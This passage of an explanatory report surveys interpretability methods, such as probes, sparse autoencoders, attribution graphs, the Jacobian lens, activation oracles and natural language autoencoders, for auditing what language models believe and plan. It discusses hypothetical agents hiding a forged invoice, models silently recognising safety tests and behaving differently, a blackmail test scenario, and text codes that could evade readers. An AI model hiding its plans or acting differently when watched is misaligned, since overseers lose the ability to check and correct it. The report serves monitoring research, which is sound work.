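His most useful example for AI comes from another essay in the same book. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was a good prediction, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the rival program amounted to "I should get my queen out early". (One could as easily say that the program *wants* its queen out, and nothing in it would state that goal either.)

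Suppose the program scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces attacked. Queens attack a lot of squares, so moves that brought the queen out would tend to score well. A reader who searched the program for a rule about queens would find nothing and might report that it had no habit of bringing the queen out. Someone who understood the scoring could predict the habit, and that giving less weight to attacked squares would weaken it. So the example counts much more against looking for stored sentences than against working out what a mechanism will do.

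Dennett points out that a brain may store beliefs explicitly without using a code that an outsider could learn. Nine light bulbs in a row, for example, have 512 patterns of on and off, enough for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, a reader can learn the system from a few examples and read the rest. If someone assigned the numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but a reader who knows 500 of the patterns still can't tell which number each of the other 12 stands for.

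### When a network's state counts as a belief

Chalmers draws two main principles from philosophers' many theories of how an internal state comes to be about something. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy. The use principle handles abstract ideas better but often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine the two.

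A locust example shows why information alone isn't enough. Dennett mentions a signal in the insect's nervous system that accurately encodes the position of its wings. When researchers replaced the signal with random input, the locust flew as well as before.

Chalmers discusses a neural network experiment that had the opposite result. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square into the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had something like a belief about the square, because the pattern both tracked the board and guided play. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each black, white or empty, and few of the beliefs an auditor cares about are so neatly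 divided.

Editing a fact in a general language model gave a more mixed result. Researchers altered GPT-J, an older open model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit had spread further than the one in Tom's brain. Yet when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had apparently changed some of the related beliefs but not all of them. Judging how much of this failure was due to the edit would also require checking whether the original model could name the tower when prompted with Paris.

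In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should tend to be correct, respect logic, work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. Accuracy plays much the same role as Lewis's charity, and Tom lacked coherence.

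*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, shows why uniformity matters. They tested two published methods for detecting from activations whether a model takes a statement to be true, and found that the methods failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to statements containing "not". A probe trained only on simple statements may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people repeat a claim.

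Chalmers observes that research of this kind has paid little attention to goals, or to any attitudes other than belief and knowledge. He also cites a classic test for desire, on which a system wants an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Applying that test requires knowing the system's beliefs first. If the payments agent sends money to a forger, it may want to pay the forger, or it may want to pay the supplier and believe that the invoice is genuine.

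### What would count against a reading

A realist about beliefs, who thinks they are really there to be found, can accept most of these objections. The realist needs only some internal state that guides behaviour consistently, not a stored sentence for every belief or an answer to every question about rabbit parts. Suppose the payments agent has a state that appears when an invoice's bank details look wrong. The state leads the agent to check its records, to answer "no" when asked whether the invoice is genuine, and to withhold payment when no deadline is pressing. If removing the state stops all of this, "the belief that the invoice is forged" is a good description of the state, because it accounts for many effects and predicts new ones.

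The reply is persuasive for states like that one, but it doesn't show that every system has them. Chalmers mentions one warning sign in edited models, which seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If the payments agent had one state for forged English invoices and an unrelated one for forged French invoices, a reader could list two beliefs. If it had thousands of such states, each tied to one wording or layout, it would be more accurate to say the agent had thousands of habits and no general belief about forgery.

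Realism would also be hard to defend if two readings of the agent's beliefs and goals fitted everything it had done so far but predicted different next actions, and nothing in its internal state favoured either reading in advance. The way the agent handled the next invoice would show which prediction was right, but not that the agent had already held the corresponding belief. Realism would be damaged most if descriptions of the agent's beliefs and goals predicted its behaviour in new situations no better than a list of what it had done in similar ones.

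## Reading a network part by part

Suppose the payments agent has one internal state that appears whenever an invoice looks forged. A reader still has to find it among millions of unlabelled numbers. The easiest way to start is with invoices the reader already knows to be forged or genuine.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a single property. To build one for forgery, a researcher runs the agent on forged and genuine invoices and, for each invoice, saves the activation at one layer and one position, such as the invoice's last token. The researcher then looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. A simple way to do this is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. A new invoice's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction, the same slot-by-slot calculation as in the readout of rain, France and contracts.

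This example applies the whole procedure to four invoices, with only three numbers per activation. The activations average (3, 2, 0) for the forged invoices and (1, 0, 2) for the genuine ones, so the direction is the difference between them, (2, 2, −2).

| Invoice | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | (5, 1, 0) | 12 |
| Forged | (1, 3, 0) | 8 |
| Genuine | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| Genuine | (1, −1, 2) | −4 |

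The average score is 10 for the forged invoices and −2 for the genuine ones, so the halfway point, 4, is a natural threshold. A fifth invoice with the activation (2, 2, 1) scores 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, and the probe classifies it as forged.

Real probes work on thousands of numbers. Researchers usually let a training procedure adjust the direction until the probe makes few mistakes, and they hold back some examples to test it on. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) also limited how many neurons a probe could use. Even with a limit of one, they found neurons that were highly relevant to particular features.

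A dot product takes almost no compute, so a company can run probes on live traffic. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls them "the dumbest possible technique" but also says researchers rely on them heavily. Anthropic used one to check whether Claude Mythos recognised its safety tests as tests, and found it did between 8 and 17% of the time.

A probe can learn the wrong feature from its training examples. If every forged invoice in the training set also demanded urgent payment, the probe may have learned to detect urgency, and would then miss a forgery with a relaxed tone. The model might also have several directions for what people regard as one concept. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor, where a probe trained on one could miss the others. A high score for "forged" also doesn't show the agent's attitude. The agent might believe that the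 invoice is a forgery, or might just have read an email about forgeries.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

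W is a grid of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. There are usually many more dictionary entries than numbers in h. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Apart from the offset, this is the sum of features from the start of the report, with estimated directions in place of the true ones. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small:

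loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active entry and is scaled by λ. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.

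The arrows for rain, France and contracts show what the penalty does. An activation that contains rain and France, each at strength 1, is (0.5, 0.87). If we ignore the offset and set λ to 0.1, there are several ways to rebuild it exactly:

| Strengths | Reconstruction loss | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 2, France 2, contracts 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rain 1, France 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A single entry for "rain in France" 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

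The penalty is lower for the second row than for the first, and the second row is the right answer. But if the dictionary has room for an entry that points straight at (0.5, 0.87), the third row has an even lower penalty. Because the loss is lower for shorter descriptions, an autoencoder can learn an entry for "rain in France" even if the model treats rain and France as two separate things.

The entries in the finished dictionary also have no names. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not require the directions to be readable. A person or another AI model has to name each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, writing down what they have in common, and testing that label by using it to predict where the entry will be active next. A label can pass this test even if it describes something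 that only coincides with what the entry does, and then fail when the texts change. Šekrst and Geld think naming is the slowest stage and the one where the method becomes less reliable.

Even a well-named entry may have little effect on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the end of such sentences and found entries that responded very strongly to particular names. The right name's raw score led by 3.73 on average, and removing such entries reduced that lead by 0.7. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. The most selective entries tended to have less effect than the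 others.

The fifteen entries accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, while the full dictionary accounted for 99.7%. The information that kept the model accurate was therefore probably in the rest of the dictionary, among entries that nobody would have labelled with a name. This is one researcher's preprint about a small model and a narrow task, but anyone who took the fifteen entries for the model's memory of who was in the shop would have badly mispredicted the effect of removing them.

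Dictionaries for larger models had other problems. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on apparently unrelated text. The dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

### The Dallas graph

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another, so Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to trace those connections. In their best-known example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. A language model might do the same, or it might reach the same answer through a stored direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

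To find out, the researchers first built a more legible stand-in for the model, called a replacement model. It keeps the attention mechanisms but replaces the other part of each layer, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with a new network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it learns to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of later layers as well as its own.

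The researchers then ran the question through the replacement model. For a single prompt, they can hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence of A on B = strength of A × weight of the link from A to B

Suppose the Texas feature has a strength of 3 and its link to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.4. The Texas feature then contributes 1.2 to the Austin feature. If a feature for capital cities contributes another 0.8, the total is 2. The researchers can work backwards from the answer, drop the small contributions, group similar features and draw what remains as a graph. In the real graph, the Texas feature became active as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin".

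The route through Texas was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and put in one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

If the model had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, this edit should not produce the capital of California. The original model must be able to take a state from the middle of its computation and find that state's capital. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, and it comes from the original model's own answer, but it doesn't show that the route through Texas is the only one. The model could also use a direct association, and inserting California might override both.

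The researchers used the replacement model to choose what to edit. As Šekrst and Geld point out, they manipulated the transcoder's features, and a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's. Two different mechanisms can have matching outputs, so part of the graph might correspond to nothing in the original. The intervention provides some protection for the parts of the graph that somebody tests, because a graph that misdescribed the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear, but it doesn't protect the untested parts.

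Researchers at Stanford University and Transluce, an AI research organisation, got a similar result without a transcoder (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). They traced questions about cities, states and capitals through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer. Llama is a different model from Claude, so this doesn't confirm the details of Anthropic's graph, but it makes the intermediate step less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

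By the standards of mind reading, the Dallas graph is strong on process, since it shows what led to what and an experiment supports it. It is weaker on content because it contains the concept "Texas" but not the claim that Dallas is in Texas, although a reader can reasonably infer that claim from the arrows. The example was also favourable. When Anthropic published the work in 2025, its researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Understanding a graph took them a few hours, even for prompts only tens of words long. Šekrst and Geld conclude that testing explanations by intervention is valid in theory but doesn't scale to models that people use billions of times a day.

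Some of that labour may be avoidable. Arora and colleagues needed only one backward pass through the model to estimate how much each neuron mattered, where the standard method they compared it with used ten. They tested the resulting circuits on grammar. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They kept the highest-ranked neurons, fixed all the others at their average values, and measured how much of the preference survived:

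(preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)

The circuit scores 95% if the full model favours "like" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the model with every neuron set to its average by 0. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, in a model with some 460,000 at every position. However, grammatical agreement is much simpler than a plan to hide a forgery, and even when a circuit reproduces a behaviour, someone still has to work out what its neurons do.

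### The dispute over legible neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they thought they could not interpret individual neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that view on 15 October 2026. His paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in modern language models have one recognisable job and that researchers can study them directly. Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. In 2020, he and other researchers presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

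He now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. He has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, for language models. In one example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated.

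This account differs from superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features together because they rarely occur together. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. He also says that ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

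For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights. He warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job.

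The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything*, a blog post on the essay and the reactions to it. News reports contrasted the two figures, but the older one was for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This figure is more useful to compare with the 1.7% because both are for the same model. The increase must come from better tools or a more generous standard, and it's hard to tell how much comes from each.

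Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and several of Cammarata's examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. A revised version of the essay says that the V-shape neuron still detects both cats and cars, so a reader who sees it become active knows there is something pointed in the picture but not which of the two it is.

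Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tries to replace judgements about meaning with predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

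The 73% is the more impressive result. Random text seldom comes near a neuron's subject, so even a vague description would do well on the first test. But the simulation covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They defend the focus on strong activations with another experiment. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's expert networks to zero, its language-modelling loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

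*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token (a word or piece of a word) to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The work is pseudonymous and has not been peer reviewed. If the figures are right, a full reading of the largest Gemma would require hundreds of thousands of correct descriptions per token, and larger models would probably need more.

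A neuron with several meanings might still be readable on any one occasion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

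The practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a probe is probably still the better tool for an auditor who already knows what to look for. Neurons are more promising when the auditor doesn't know, and they helped to find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

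Nanda's other objection is that neurons could represent something together that none of them represents alone, even if each had one clear meaning. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Similarly, an engineer can say exactly what each transistor in the video-game chip does without knowing which game is running. The 95% and 73% figures both measure how well a description fits one neuron, so a model could score highly on both while a plan spread over thousands of neurons went unnoticed.

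## Turning a network's state into words

Even a reader with a perfect description of every neuron would still have to work out what thousands of them mean together. Other methods translate a whole activation into words. Depending on the method, the result is a ranked list of words, an answer to a question or a short piece of prose. All of these are easier to read than a list of features, but errors in fluent text can be hard to notice.

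### The Jacobian lens

A transformer applies its unembedding matrix only at the last layer, to give every token a score. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix at earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network and worse further back, where the layers encode information differently.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to each slot of the residual stream at one layer would change each slot at the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. The results form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. They do this for 1,000 prompts and average the grids:

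J = average of (change in the final stream at position t or later ÷ change in this layer's stream at position t)

To read an activation h from that layer, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, with U as the unembedding matrix:

word scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

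The averaging matters because one pattern can have very different effects in different contexts. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, a pattern raises the score for "eight" by 0.9 in one prompt, where the model is counting legs, and has no effect on that score in the rest. Its average effect on "eight" is 0.0009. If the same pattern raises the score for "spider" by 0.1 in nearly every prompt, its average effect on "spider" is about a hundred times as large, so the lens will list "spider" far above "eight".

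The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, so the researchers could measure how much of the spider and ant directions each activation contained and swap the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of spider and 0.2 of ant would end up with 0.2 of spider and 3 of ant, and nothing else in it would change. After the swap, the model answered 6.

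Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. If the spider direction just had a bit of "8" mixed into it, and the ant direction a bit of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

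The lens can also find plans. When the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the line had begun, and the line ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was already influencing the wording that led up to it.

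The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it has no entry for most phrases or for names that the model splits into pieces, though the researchers describe extensions for some of these. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise. A list of words also contains no claims or attitudes, so "forged", "summary" and "omit" could come from the payments agent's plan or from a rule against it.

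### A small workspace

The researchers built the lens to find what a model could say, then discovered that the model reasons with the same patterns. They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few lens directions can account for. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

That small share has a large effect on the model's answers. For each of 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the hidden step without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. They split it into a J-space part and a remainder, then separately swapped each part for its counterpart from another concept. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which was several times larger,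 did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from getting back into the J-space.

Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the J-space every time, so a reader could not tell from the word alone whether the model was using it.

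Sometimes a model uses information that is missing from the J-space. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how long each line is, but the lens showed no numbers while it did this. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same edit had no effect on where it broke lines.

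The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. The model did better at arithmetic when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps held information that the J-space no longer could.

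If the payments agent decides to hide a forgery by reasoning about it, the steps will probably pass through the part of the network that the lens reads best. But the lens may show an auditor nothing if hiding problems has become as automatic for the agent as breaking lines.

The name "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. According to the theory, we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the findings at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the work a landmark in consciousness research and describe swapping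 the contents of the workspace as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

They also list differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once, in one direction, though each new token builds on the earlier ones. People can hold about three or four things in working memory, compared with the model's 25 active directions. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several directions can belong to one idea, and later analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

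The most important addition since the paper's first draft is evidence of something like ignition in a model. Ignition is neuroscientists' term for the way a faint image tends either to enter a person's awareness or not, with little in between. The researchers fed the model mixtures of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other. They measured this without the lens, so the lens is unlikely to have produced the change at that depth.

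Most of the evidence still comes from one company's work on its own models. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, in the same set of commentaries. Patrick Butlin and others at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace, and much less sure that we can learn anything about experience from it. The spider swap works regardless of the answer to the question about experience.

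### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave their oracles a prompt with some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, they added the activation v to the residual stream h at each placeholder, after adjusting its length to match:

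new stream = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for length, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. Training used about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions the other model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activation.

In the hardest test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal state. Although low, 21% is impressive because the word appeared nowhere in the text and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training. The researchers wrote two versions of each question and reported results for the one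 that did better on a separate set of prompts.

An oracle's performance can depend heavily on the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names. They used a basic training recipe and think a better one might reduce both problems.

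A more persistent difficulty is that the question supplies a clue. If an auditor asks whether the payments agent thinks an invoice is forged, the question suggests a plausible answer, and the oracle may guess. If the auditor doesn't ask about forgery, nothing prompts the oracle to mention it. Researchers also can't train an oracle directly on hidden plans in ordinary models, because training requires examples with known answers.

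### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal does without questions. A natural language autoencoder has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but the code in the middle is English text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject. The first, the verbalizer, takes in an activation where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the same reconstruction loss as in a sparse autoencoder, averaged over many activations:

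loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. To score the result, the researchers compare the loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

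This loss doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers prevent this with a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both halves of the autoencoder train on these descriptions first. The penalty then limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the style it has learned.

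Two copies of the same model could also develop a private code that looks like English. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French, and the score dropped only slightly each time. So most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. But in the warm start, the verbalizer learned to write from one model's guesses about what another was thinking, so its text would sound like a record of thoughts whether or not it was one.

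A score of 0.8 also doesn't show that a reconstruction captured the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in an activation, so a reconstruction could miss all of it and still score 0.8. That probably doesn't happen, since a verbalizer should be good at capturing what a model can put into words.

The researchers therefore tested whether the text was related to the subject's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the subject had written any of the second line. The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the subject's activation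 at the line break.

This worked about half the time. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme didn't change. They suggest the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

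The verbalizer also confabulates, meaning that it generates fluent statements about an internal state or its context that are false or unsupported. These are easiest to catch when they concern the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included a false statement that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. False statements were common, and training did not change their frequency. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

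The researchers therefore read the text for themes and treat it as a source of hypotheses. This approach had its best success with early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's text kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. An auditor with an oracle would have had to think of asking about the user's native language. The text led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

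### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in normal use. Researchers usually look for remarks about being tested in what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in the verbalizer's text.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the reported run, it didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

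To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the verbalizer's text at each one. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 texts suggested that the model knew it was being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never said in its responses that it was being evaluated. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, 2 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

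Counting a response as aware when just one of its 50 texts is flagged magnifies small grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model expressed openly, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

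The comparisons came out as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same. Pushing the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it. These results are evidence that the model has an internal state that distinguishes tests from normal use, but it is harder to say what that state is.

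### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that this is a weakness of the whole method. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about which words the state is active on. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might hardly change. Testing by intervention would show that the claim is false, because changing the state would not have the effects the claim predicts.

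"Radical Interpretability" applies this to the evaluation-awareness study. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks, or the typical layout of a benchmark question, would respond to all the same comparisons as a model's belief that it is being tested. Some of the study's own examples make this a serious possibility. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise the format of a well-known coding benchmark without concluding anything about its own situation.

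Later the same month, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) quantified the general objection in a small experiment on verbalizer texts for 40 conversations. It used the reconstructor as the judge, scoring each text by how close the resulting reconstruction came to the true activation. The right text scored higher than texts written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

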